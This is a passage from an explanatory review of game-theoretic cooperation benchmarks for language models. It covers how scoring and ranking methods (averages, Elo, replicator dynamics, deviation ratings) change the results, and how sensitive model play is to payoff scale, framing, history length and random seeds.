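| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

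Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. Their scoring method may partly explain it. They weight each round by its chance of occurring, so a lower continuation probability gives the early rounds more weight. If cooperation starts high and declines as bad records accumulate, lowering that probability will raise the score even if the models play the same way.

Suppose, for example, that models cooperate 73% of the time in the first three rounds and 17% afterwards. The first three rounds carry a weight of 1 − δ³, so the score is

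0.73 × (1 − δ³) + 0.17 × δ³

This gives 0.54, 0.44 and 0.32 for the three continuation probabilities, close to the published scores for the simpler records. The two cooperation rates are invented, but the models cooperated more often with partners who had no record, which suggests a decline of this kind. Under repetition, most models kept cooperating, and scores barely depended on the continuation probability.

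The pattern may also be partly noise. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each condition three times. The payoff fell steadily with the continuation probability for only two of the six players, and with the detailed records, even the average payoff did not fall steadily.

Players also did best when they saw two rounds of history instead of three or four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this may be because language models handle long histories badly.

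### Why gossip did better than records

Models cooperated 86% of the time on average in ALIGN. For the simpler records in the prisoner's dilemma, *CoopEval* reports a rescaled payoff of 0.41, which equals the cooperation rate in its version of the game. But a good reputation is worth much more in ALIGN. The condition that Geng and colleagues derived, γqb > c, gives a rough comparison if γ is the discount factor or continuation probability and q is the chance that the next partner acts on reputation. Under this condition, q must exceed 1/(0.99 × 5), or about 20%, in ALIGN and 1/(0.8 × 2), or 62.5%, in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma. A player who is unsure whether others care about reputation can therefore have good reason to cooperate in ALIGN and defect in *CoopEval*. Models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of the explanations they gave in *CoopEval*'s reputation games.

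The incentives probably do not explain the whole difference. With a discount factor of 0.5, ALIGN's players need q to exceed 40%, yet they cooperated 66% of the time. The order of moves matters too, since ALIGN's average fell to 65% when both players moved at once, as they do in *CoopEval*.

Agreement on what counts as good behaviour may also be part of the explanation. In ALIGN, agents can all understand praise and criticism as judgements of behaviour, and cooperation fell greatly when the simple signals had no agreed meaning. *CoopEval* shows players only neutral action tags and points, so each player must work out for itself whether a past defection was justified.

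ALIGN's agents also play with copies of themselves, which are likely to interpret a message in the same way. *CoopEval* mixes models that may interpret the same record differently. Some of these models also exploit others. With detailed records, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.947 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point that each player gets if nobody contributes. It could average less than 1 only by contributing while others kept their units.

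Neither study compares gossip with accurate records under the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues analyse a game in which everyone sees every act, but their experiments compare gossip only with silence and simple signals. Giving ALIGN's agents a public list of past acts, with the same payoffs and discount factor, would separate the effect of the messages from that of the incentives.

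## Turning play into a score and a ranking

When the games are over, researchers know what each agent earned against each of the others. To rank the agents, they have to reduce each agent's results to one number, and different methods can produce different rankings from the same results. For example, suppose three strategies, always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, play ten-round games with Axelrod's payoffs, each against the other two and against itself. The table shows the points earned by the strategy in each row.

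| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

### Averages and an extra copy

The simplest score is the average of each row. Always defect leads with 24.67 points, followed by tit for tat with 23 and always cooperate with 20. If someone enters a second copy of tit for tat, both copies average 24.75, always cooperate averages 22.5, and always defect averages 22. Always defect drops from first place to last, although every strategy plays as before. The average gives each entry the same weight, so the copy doubles the weight of tit for tat as an opponent. Against tit for tat, always defect earns 14 points, while the other strategies earn 30.

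The ranking also depends on whether strategies play against themselves. Without those games, the defector averages 32 points, tit for tat 19.5 and always cooperate 15. If a second copy of tit for tat is added, the defector still leads it by 26 points to 23, and tit for tat moves ahead only with a third copy. Tewolde and colleagues include games between copies of a model. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a set of 22 games for language models, leaves them out, so a model that does well with its own copies gains from this in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark but not in *SocialGym*.

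Ranking by cooperation rate gives a different order, with always cooperate at 100%, tit for tat at 70% and always defect at 0%. The extra copy raises tit for tat's rate to 77.5% because it meets more partners that cooperate. The rate also doesn't measure what cooperation earns, so always cooperate gets a perfect rate even though it earns nothing from always defect.

### Rescaled payoffs and group welfare

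Researchers who combine several games usually rescale the payoffs first:

score = (points − points if all defect) / (points if all cooperate − points if all defect)

In the example, universal defection earns each player 10 points and universal cooperation earns 30. After rescaling, the original averages become 0.73 for the defector, 0.65 for tit for tat and 0.50 for always cooperate. Rescaling cannot change the ranking within one game.

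An individual player can score above 1, the score each player gets under full cooperation. The defector scores 2 against always cooperate, which scores −0.5. In the games with contracts in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14. Full cooperation gives the players the largest possible total in these games, so the excess over 1 came from other players' earnings. A high individual score can therefore reflect good cooperation or successful exploitation.

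Group welfare, the average score of all players, avoids this problem. It is 0.63 for the original field in the example and 0.68 with the extra copy. But it describes a whole field and does not rank the agents in it. Agents can be ranked by the average combined points of every pair they belong to. Always cooperate comes first with 56.7 points, ahead of tit for tat with 47.7 and always defect with 31. This measure ignores which agent gets the points. When always cooperate plays always defect, they make 50 points together, and always cooperate gets full credit for them even though they all go to always defect.

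The ideal protocol Smith and colleagues describe for the Concordia contest measures cooperation more directly, scoring each agent by the share of all agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. This rewards an agent for getting others to cooperate and avoids comparing one player's gains with another's, but the designers must decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative.

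### Ratings based on wins

Agents can also be ranked by how often they outscore their opponent. In the example, the defector beats always cooperate by 50 to 0 and tit for tat by 14 to 9, while the other two tie with each other. If a tie counts as half a win and self-play is left out, the defector has a win rate of 100% and the others have 25% each. With the extra copy, the defector stays at 100% and the others rise to 33%.

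The copy does not change the ranking, but only because a win rate discards most of the information. Tit for tat limits the defector to 14 points and always cooperate gives it 50, yet each counts as one loss. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as a draw.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert wins and losses into a scale of strength. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted chance that i beats j is

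1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

In Elo, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The software adjusts the ratings until these predictions fit the results as well as possible. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo was designed for zero-sum games. In a social dilemma, it has all the problems of counting wins. The ratings in the example have no finite solution, because the defector always wins and a larger lead always fits the results better. Programs usually prevent this by penalising extreme ratings.

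He et al. tested ten models and counted the higher score in each game as a win. They calculated Elo ratings for 18 competitive games and reported win rates between pairs of models for four games of cooperation and coordination. Leaving those four games out of the Elo ratings keeps them from distorting the overall rating. But a model still raises its win rate by outscoring its partner, even where both could have earned more by cooperating.

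The problem can also affect games classed as competitive. In a bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. He et al. treat this as a strategic weakness because it lets the opponent gain more. But for a player who only wants tokens, a smaller share can be better than no deal.

The LessWrong post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* reports a larger tournament that also ranks models by wins. More than 100 language models played about 10,000 games, or roughly two for each pair. A model wins by defecting while its opponent cooperates, so a model that always defects can never lose. The ranking therefore measures how often a model exploits others and avoids being exploited, not how much the models earned together.

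According to the post, smaller models defected more than larger ones from the same series. GLM-4.5 reached the top 15 while cooperating a great deal, often by persuading its opponent to accept a draw. The correlation between defection rate and win rate was below 0.5, which the post cites as evidence that ruthlessness alone does not guarantee success.

That conclusion is reasonable. If opponents cooperated equally often with every model, a model's win rate would be its defection rate multiplied by the opponents' cooperation rate, and the correlation between the two would be close to 1. The low correlation suggests that opponents' choices depended on which model they faced, though chance also weakens the correlation. Skill at persuasion may therefore explain part of the ranking. But a model that persuades its opponent to cooperate wins only if it then defects, and gets a draw if it keeps its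 word.

### Scores after selection

The scores so far assume a fixed mix of opponents. Replicator dynamics, which Axelrod used to simulate repeated tournaments, lets the mix change. If the three strategies in the example start with equal shares, the defector grows from 33% to 41% of the population in four generations. By then always cooperate has shrunk to 20%, so the defector has fewer players to exploit and starts to decline, falling below 1% by the eighteenth generation. The population ends with about 86% tit for tat and 14% always cooperate.

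Researchers can then score every strategy, including those that have died out, against this final population. Tit for tat and always cooperate both earn 30 points, and the defector earns 19. The tied scores don't show that always cooperate survived because tit for tat made defection unprofitable.

The result also depends on the starting shares. If always cooperate starts with 90% of the population and the others with 5% each, the defector takes over completely. Copies of a strategy still affect the result under selection. When a second tit for tat starts with the same share as every other entry, the defector disappears sooner, but the defector's final score rises from 19 to about 22. This is because always cooperate's share shrinks less before the defector disappears, which leaves more players that a defector could exploit.

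Tewolde and colleagues start with equal shares of their six models and run 1,000 steps. At each step, they multiply a model's share by e raised to 0.1 times its payoff, then rescale the shares to add up to 1. Adding the same number of points to every payoff doesn't change the shares, unlike in Axelrod's version.

In Tewolde and colleagues' games, selection raised average welfare from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition. Welfare reached 1.00 with mediators or contracts, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any mechanism. The high scores show that cooperation can survive when users switch to better-performing models, but after selection they are too close to distinguish the three successful mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate such scores for their reputation games, in which players constantly change partners and a payoff does not belong to one fixed combination of models.

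In the Moran process, which works with small populations, chance can change the outcome. In a population of three agents, one for each strategy in the example, that play only one another, the defector takes over in 54% of runs, tit for tat in 31% and always cooperate in 15%. If the strategies were equally good, each would take over in a third of runs. The defector does well here because no agent starts with a partner of its own kind, and tit for tat can disappear before it can spread. In a very large population with the same payoffs and equal starting shares, the defector would die out.

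Alongside the share of runs won, Zúñiga Bolívar reports a simpler index:

index = average payoff of aggressive agents / average payoff of cooperative agents

Both averages give equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. An index below 1 means cooperative agents earn more. In the three-strategy example, with tit for tat as the neutral strategy, the index is 24.67/20 = 1.23, even though replicator dynamics eventually removes the defector.

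The published results show a similar gap between the index and selection. With the prose prompt, the index was 0.822 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.825 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Yet when all attitudes started equally common, aggressive agents took over in 24% of runs with Gemini's strategies and only 12% with GPT's. The two sets of strategies differ in how they do against aggressive opponents, as these payoffs per round show:

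| Strategies written by | Aggressive agent against aggressive | Cooperative agent against aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.98 | 2.39 |

Once aggressive agents are common, Gemini's cooperative agents earn less than the aggressive ones, while GPT's cooperative agents earn more than the aggressive ones and can recover. The index doesn't show this difference because it is an average.

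### Earlier ways to deal with copies

Whether a copy should affect a ranking depends on what the set of agents represents. If half of the agents that people use play tit for tat, doing well against it should count for more. But most benchmarks include whichever models the researchers could afford or found interesting. If the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in *CoopEval* play alike, for example, the second adds little information but changes every agent's average. Developers could also raise a model's rank by entering many copies of an opponent it does well against. For these reasons, some researchers want ratings to stay the same when someone adds an exact copy, a property called clone invariance.

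Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with three agents, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. They measure each result by its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which is 4.6 for a 99% chance of winning. Every agent averages zero. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's average to −1.15 and raises B's to 1.15, because C almost always beats A and loses to B.

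Their solution, Nash averaging, uses a game in which two players each choose a mix of agents and try to beat the other's mix. Each agent's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most even one. In the circle, each agent makes up one third of the mix. Adding a second C splits C's third between the two copies and leaves every rating at zero.

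Nash averaging works only for zero-sum results, so it cannot use the payoffs of a social dilemma directly. If researchers give it wins and losses from the three-strategy example, the equilibrium mix contains only the defector, which beats both of the others. Adding copies of an agent then doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking still rewards exploitation. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that users cannot choose the weights and that the results depend on which agents are included.

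Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) show in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that adding copies of an agent can badly distort Elo ratings. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because results against B dominate the calculation. They also object to Nash averaging because it needs scores on a comparable scale, may base its ratings on only a few of the available tasks, and can produce considerably different ratings when the set of agents changes.

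One proposal is to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and to combine the rankings with a voting rule. Some rules limit the effect of adding copies of an agent. One of these, maximal lotteries, uses a two-player game in which each player picks an agent. A player's payoff is the number of tasks that rank their agent above the other player's, minus the number that rank it below. The winners are the agents picked with positive probability at equilibrium. Voting uses only the order of the agents on each task, so tasks can be scored in different units, but the size of the differences between scores is lost.

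In a tournament, each agent can be both a candidate and a test for the others, so adding copies of an agent can also change the ranking. Suppose that each opponent in the three-strategy example counts as one vote for whichever strategy earns more against it. The defector earns more than tit for tat against always cooperate and always defect, but less against tit for tat, so it wins by two votes to one. Adding a second tit for tat ties the vote, and adding a third makes tit for tat the winner. Voting rules that stop copied candidates from changing the result don't prevent this, because each copy also adds a vote. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately let repeated tasks count, so that evaluators can give important tasks more weight by repeating them.

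The choice of games can have a similar effect. In *SocialGym*, games with hidden roles provide 43% of the episodes behind the overall rating. Giving all five families of games equal weight produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.96, so the imbalance mattered little. But the overall rating still hides large differences between games, since Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three of them.

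### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend clone invariance to games that are not zero-sum and can have any number of players. Their method imagines a coordinator who assigns strategies to the players according to a plan. The plan is a list of combinations of strategies, each with a probability. Before the coordinator draws a combination, a player may choose to ignore the plan and commit to one fixed strategy. If nobody can gain by doing this, the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The rating of a strategy is

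rating = expected points from committing to it − expected points from following the plan

In an equilibrium, no rating is above zero, and the best strategies are those that a player would lose least by committing to.

Many plans can be equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. It chooses plans that make the highest rating as low as possible, so that a player loses as much as possible even with the best deviation. It then fixes the ratings that have reached this limit and repeats the process for the remaining strategies until all have a rating.

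In the three-strategy example, the resulting plan assigns tit for tat to both players 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it assigns always cooperate to one player and always defect to the other, with each player equally likely to get either strategy. The next table shows the calculation.

| Choice | Expected points | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | 26.98 | |
| Commit to always defect | 23.66 | −3.32 |
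| Commit to tit for tat | 23.66 | −3.32 |
| Commit to always cooperate | 20.94 | −6.04 |

Adding a second copy of tit for tat changes none of these ratings. However the plan divides tit for tat's 40% between the two copies, every deviation earns the same as before. The new copy is also rated −3.32. Average payoff ranked the defector first in one field and last in the other, while deviation ratings tied it with tit for tat in both.

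Ties of this kind are common. Marris and colleagues applied the method to Livebench, an 18-task test of language models, and found that four models from 2024 shared first place, each with different strengths. They argue that such models should share a rank unless evaluators make further assumptions about which tasks matter.

The ratings still depend on which distinct strategies are included. Without always cooperate, the defector and tit for tat tie at −0.94. The plan that produces this tie assigns mutual defection 94% of the time and earns only 11.2 points, while two players using tit for tat would earn 30. Marris and colleagues justify their way of choosing a plan partly by arguing that the strictest equilibria tend to have higher payoffs, but the opposite happens here. A good deviation rating is therefore not evidence that an agent cooperates or that its group does well.

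### Three rankings of the same models

Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs, payoffs after selection and ranks from deviation ratings, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters. The table shows averages over three repeats of the public goods game with contracts, where full cooperation earns each player 1.5 points. In the last column, lower ranks are better and tied models each get the average of their places.

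| Model | Average payoff | Payoff after selection | Deviation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.776 | 1.472 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.642 | 1.498 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.605 | 1.458 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.497 | 1.499 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.261 | 1.360 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.846 | 1.153 | 2.7 |

Qwen3-30B has the highest average payoff, 1.776, but comes third after selection. In one example that Tewolde and colleagues plot, it falls further, from second in the even starting population to second-worst at the end. Its average payoff is more than a player can get from full cooperation, so part of it must have come from other players, through contract payments or free riding. Qwen probably loses this income as selection changes the population, much as the defector in the three-strategy example runs out of cooperators.

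Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest payoff both before and after selection, yet it ties with two other models for the best deviation rank. Its low average may come largely from a few unfavourable match-ups. Tewolde and colleagues find that Claude is sometimes too generous in games with contracts, and that this usually stops being a problem once GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defect, become rarer. An average that counts every model equally gives those two a third of the weight, whereas the plan behind a deviation rating can give them very little.

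## When the same game is described differently

Every ranking is based on the models' moves, which can change with details of the prompt that leave the game unchanged. Two descriptions give the same game if they offer the same actions, possibly under different names, and each combination of actions gives the same payoffs in both. Theory predicts exactly zero difference in play between the two descriptions for a player who cares only about the stated payoffs, which makes comparing them a useful test.

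### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number λ changes the gaps between them, but never which of two moves pays more. Best replies stay the same, and so do the equilibria, since in an equilibrium every player makes a best reply. The threshold for grim trigger doesn't move either, because λ cancels:

(λT − λR) / (λT − λP) = (T − R) / (T − P)

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models follow this rule. Their prompt presents the iterated prisoner's dilemma as a criminal interrogation with penalties, so lower numbers are better. Option A is to defect and option B is to cooperate. A lone defector gets 0, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 6 each, and a lone cooperator gets 10. They multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01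 and 1,000.

Five models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line gave each player a persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish.", which makes four pairings. With ten repeats of every combination, there were 5 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 10,000 games. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent, averaged over languages and personas.

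| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 | Lowest of ten scales | Highest of ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 49.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 27.4 | 91.0 |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at scale 1. GPT also cooperated more at larger scales, while Gemini and Qwen cooperated somewhat less. These changes partly cancel out, so the five-model average varied by only 15 percentage points, less than GPT, Gemini or Grok did individually.

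Higher stakes alone do not explain the models' behavior. Grok's cooperation rate fell from 88% at scale 10 to 65% at scale 100, then rose to 87% at scale 1,000. Its rate also varied by 76 percentage points in the opening round, before it had seen any moves, so the numbers in the prompt must have affected it directly.

### Languages and personas

At scale 1, Claude cooperated in 69% of decisions in Chinese and 26% in Vietnamese. The effect of scale also depended on the language, ranging from 8 points for Qwen in French to 86 points for Grok in English.

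These differences may come from a flaw in the prompts rather than from the languages themselves. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. If a model follows this instruction and treats the numbers as rewards, B becomes the dominant move, earning 10 instead of 6 against A and 2 instead of 0 against B, and A becomes the cooperative one. Han and colleagues would still record B as cooperation. They kept the flaw to match an earlier protocol, and they warn against attributing differences between the prompts to language alone. Comparing scales within one language is safer because the wording stays the same.

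The personas produced the strangest results. The next table shows the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points. At the two smallest scales, every penalty in the prompt is 1 or less.

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
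| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the small scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Qwen and Grok still did, but Claude and Gemini cooperated less, and the persona made almost no difference to GPT.

Han and colleagues think the crime story may explain the results for Qwen and Grok, because a "cooperative" suspect might cooperate with the police instead of the accomplice. Mistaking penalties for rewards would produce the same pattern, since a selfish player would then choose B, the cooperative option. The researchers checked that their records matched the payoffs, but not whether the models understood the payoffs. Qwen's overall cooperation rate of 44%, an average of 7% with the cooperative persona and 80% with the selfish one, is therefore hard to interpret.

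Another weak point is that the software recorded a defection after three failed attempts to get a readable move. If unreadable replies were more common at some scales than at others, this rule would lower measured cooperation there and could create a difference, although Han and colleagues argue that it could only make the measured effect of scale smaller. Gemini was not affected, because it gave a readable answer at the first attempt in all 40,000 decisions. The researchers have no such counts for the other four models, only a check designed to flag when more than 2% of moves were defections recorded by this rule.

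### A study in which scale made no difference

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its points and how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. Most of the models defected at low similarity and cooperated at high similarity. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 and by 10 did not change this pattern and hardly affected the similarity level at which the models switched.

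The two studies don't really conflict. Kundu and colleagues covered only scales from 1 to 10. Within that range, no model tested by Han and colleagues moved more than about 10 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which both studies tested, moved less than 3. With ten samples per condition and standard errors of up to 17 points, Kundu and colleagues could easily have missed shifts of this size.

The models in the two studies also reached their decisions differently. Kundu and colleagues had them reason in writing, and many calculated expected payoffs. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above one half. Multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change that threshold. Han and colleagues report about 80,000 output tokens (words or parts of words) for 40,000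 decisions, or about two per decision, so their models can hardly have written down any reasoning. Written calculation may well protect a model from irrelevant changes of scale, but neither study tested this. The prompts also differed, since Kundu and colleagues used rewards instead of penalties and had no crime story or personas.

Scale can affect a score even if the models ignore it. Under replicator dynamics, larger payoffs only speed up the same changes. But in simulations of small populations, an agent often copies another with probability

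1 / (1 + e^(−βλ(π₂ − π₁)))

where π₁ is its own payoff before scaling, π₂ is the other agent's, and β sets how much payoffs matter. When λ is tiny, copying is close to a coin toss. When λ is large, agents almost always copy whoever earned more. In such a simulation of four classical strategies, Han and colleagues found that always defect made up 27% of the population in the long run at scale 0.01 and practically all of it at scale 100. Any benchmark that scores models after this kind of selection has to specify its units.

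### Stories around the payoffs

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four single-round games, each with five cover stories, and ran each combination 300 times. One story was a meeting between two chief executives, and another was a chat between friends looking for a compromise. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates off the published charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated as a chief executive but cooperated 99% of the time as a friend. LLaMa-2's cooperation rate rose from 3% to 91%, and GPT-3.5's from 9% to 32%.

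GPT-4 often justified cooperating with a friend by citing the value of a long-term relationship, even though the game had only one round. It may have been treating that round as part of a repeated game, in which cooperation can be rational.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no new games. They calculated a robustness score, which is 1 if a model plays identically with both stories, and then shrank every difference by 30% as a deliberate stress test. Their main figure, a 31-point rise in cooperation between friends, is therefore 70% of the roughly 44 points in the charts. GPT-3.5 had the highest robustness score, 0.967, but it still played one of the four games badly. In that game, cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time as a chief executive and 43% as a friend.

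*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for newer models. The researchers wrote 490 prisoner's dilemmas as high-stakes stories, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models cooperated in 47% of cases on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories made most models more selfish. Across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of choices that were best for both players together fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, models defected, which is the equilibrium move, about 91% of the time.

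Part of this change may be reasonable. An arms race endangers people outside the game, and the payoff table doesn't include them. A model that takes harm to them into account therefore has an extra reason to cooperate when the game is described as an arms race rather than only as numbers.

That explanation doesn't cover wording changes that add nobody to the situation. A player that is 80% similar to another is also 20% different from it. When Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" and adjusted the percentages, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini played much as before, but Gemma 4 cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect from a group dilemma with 82 models. The models chose one of the two options in 4.3% of trials under one wording and in 68.8%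 under a logically equivalent one.

### How much history the prompt contains

The length of the history affects more than how the game is described, because it determines what a player can respond to. But a player with a longer record could still use tit for tat, which needs only the last round.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The prompts contained between 0 and 80 past rounds. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for five of the models.

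| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 rounds shown | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 rounds shown | Public goods, 2 rounds shown | Public goods, 80 rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 | 21 | 44 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 75 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 100 | 74 | 53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they could see at least one past round. Longer histories reduced cooperation more in the other games. Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, but this count includes every combination that failed to stay at 95% or above. For example, it includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, which cooperated 38% of the time with two rounds of history and 35% with 80.

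To test whether prompt length was the problem, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the models were mainly reacting to the content of the record rather than to its length. One would expect this from players that reciprocate. Shortening the history works like forgiveness because old defections drop out of view.

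Written reasoning generally made the decline worse. In one game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first. Even if reasoning protects models from irrelevant changes of scale, it evidently doesn't make them more forgiving.

### Games the models have read about

Textbooks and research papers discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model may recognise the game and repeat material from its training data. Researchers use neutral labels and cover stories to prevent this.

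*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that such precautions may not be enough. It criticises an experiment in which models repeatedly chose between labels such as F and J and gradually settled on a shared convention. The models might have known from the literature that such games converge. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters acknowledge that a model can recognise a repeated coordination game when asked. They answer that a model cannot use this knowledge to predict which convention will win, because that depends on the history of play. This defence is reasonable for their experiment but helps little with the prisoner's dilemma, because the literature describes both its equilibrium and its most successful strategies.

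There is some direct evidence that models recognize the game. When Kundu and colleagues replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes, the models filled in numbers themselves, usually the standard payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters' reply also mentions informal tests from early 2024 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Most models described their choices as based on existing research, which is weaker evidence because a model's account of its own choice may be wrong.

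Cobben and colleagues show that disguising a game changes play, but their results don't show that this happens because agents no longer recognise the game. The stories may instead give them better reasons to cooperate. Two people who sorted 30 of the stories by type of game agreed on 26 of them, so the structure remains fairly visible to someone who knows the games. A cleaner test would use a dull story with the same payoffs and no consequences for outsiders, such as two players exchanging coloured tokens.

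### People respond to wording and stakes too

Human players are not perfectly consistent either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people's rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the game's name suggested a community or a market. People also respond to the amount of money at stake, although Han and colleagues note that these effects are usually modest.

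Some of the changes in how models play are reasonable. A game's name or story suggests how others are likely to behave, and a player who wants to cooperate only with cooperators should use that information, so a model that cooperates more with friends than with business rivals isn't necessarily confused. Theory also doesn't require people to play the same way for ten dollars as for a thousand. The rule that scaling the payoffs shouldn't change play applies to utility, meaning how much a player values an outcome, and a hundred times as much money may not be worth a hundred times as much to someone.

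The effect of scale is much harder to excuse in this way. The penalties in the prompt had no real consequences for the models, and much of the change occurred between numbers so small that no person would see a meaningful difference in stakes. Changing the stakes of a game also tends to shift people's behavior in the same direction, while the models moved in opposite directions. With the English prompts, Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 94% of decisions at scale 0.01 to 60% at scale 1,000, while Grok's rose from 14% to 100%. If a researcher had tested only one of these scales, their conclusion about which model was more cooperative would have depended on which scale they chose.

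## Random seeds, repeats and error bars

Two runs with the same prompt, payoffs and opponents can give different cooperation rates. Researchers therefore repeat their experiments and report a standard error, which estimates how far a result typically lies from the average of unlimited repeats. With plenty of data, a range of two standard errors on either side of the result will include that average about 95% of the time. This works only if they repeat everything that could have turned out differently and count only independent results.

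### Where chance enters

A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. Running the program again with the same seed repeats those choices exactly. Researchers control the seed of their own software, but the language model usually runs on a company's servers.

| Source of chance | Does the seed of the researchers' software fix it? |
|---|---|
| The words the model produces | No |
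| The first strategies a model writes | No, but researchers can save the text and reuse it |
| Drawing a move from probabilities the model has stated | Yes, if the model states the same probabilities again |
| Who meets whom | Yes |
| When a game with a random ending stops | Yes |
| Accidental changes to moves | Yes |
| Which agents get copied or replaced in a small population | Yes, if the payoffs are the same |

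Some model providers accept a seed with each request, but researchers can't rely on this. Vallinder and Hughes sampled without seeds because not all providers supported them, although a caption in their paper mentions "distinct random seeds". Han and colleagues requested the same seeds at every payoff scale, but their published data don't include the seed values or show whether the providers used them.

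A seed is also useless if the provider changes the model behind a name. Four of the six model names that Han and colleagues used include a date, which ties each name to a particular version. They left one of the other two models out of their main results because its provider had labelled it a preview.

Researchers can reduce the randomness in a model's replies by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. At zero it always picks the most likely word, though small differences in the servers' arithmetic can still change a reply. Some experiments need randomness. Vallinder and Hughes set the temperature to 0.8 because their agents must start with different strategies for selection to have an effect.

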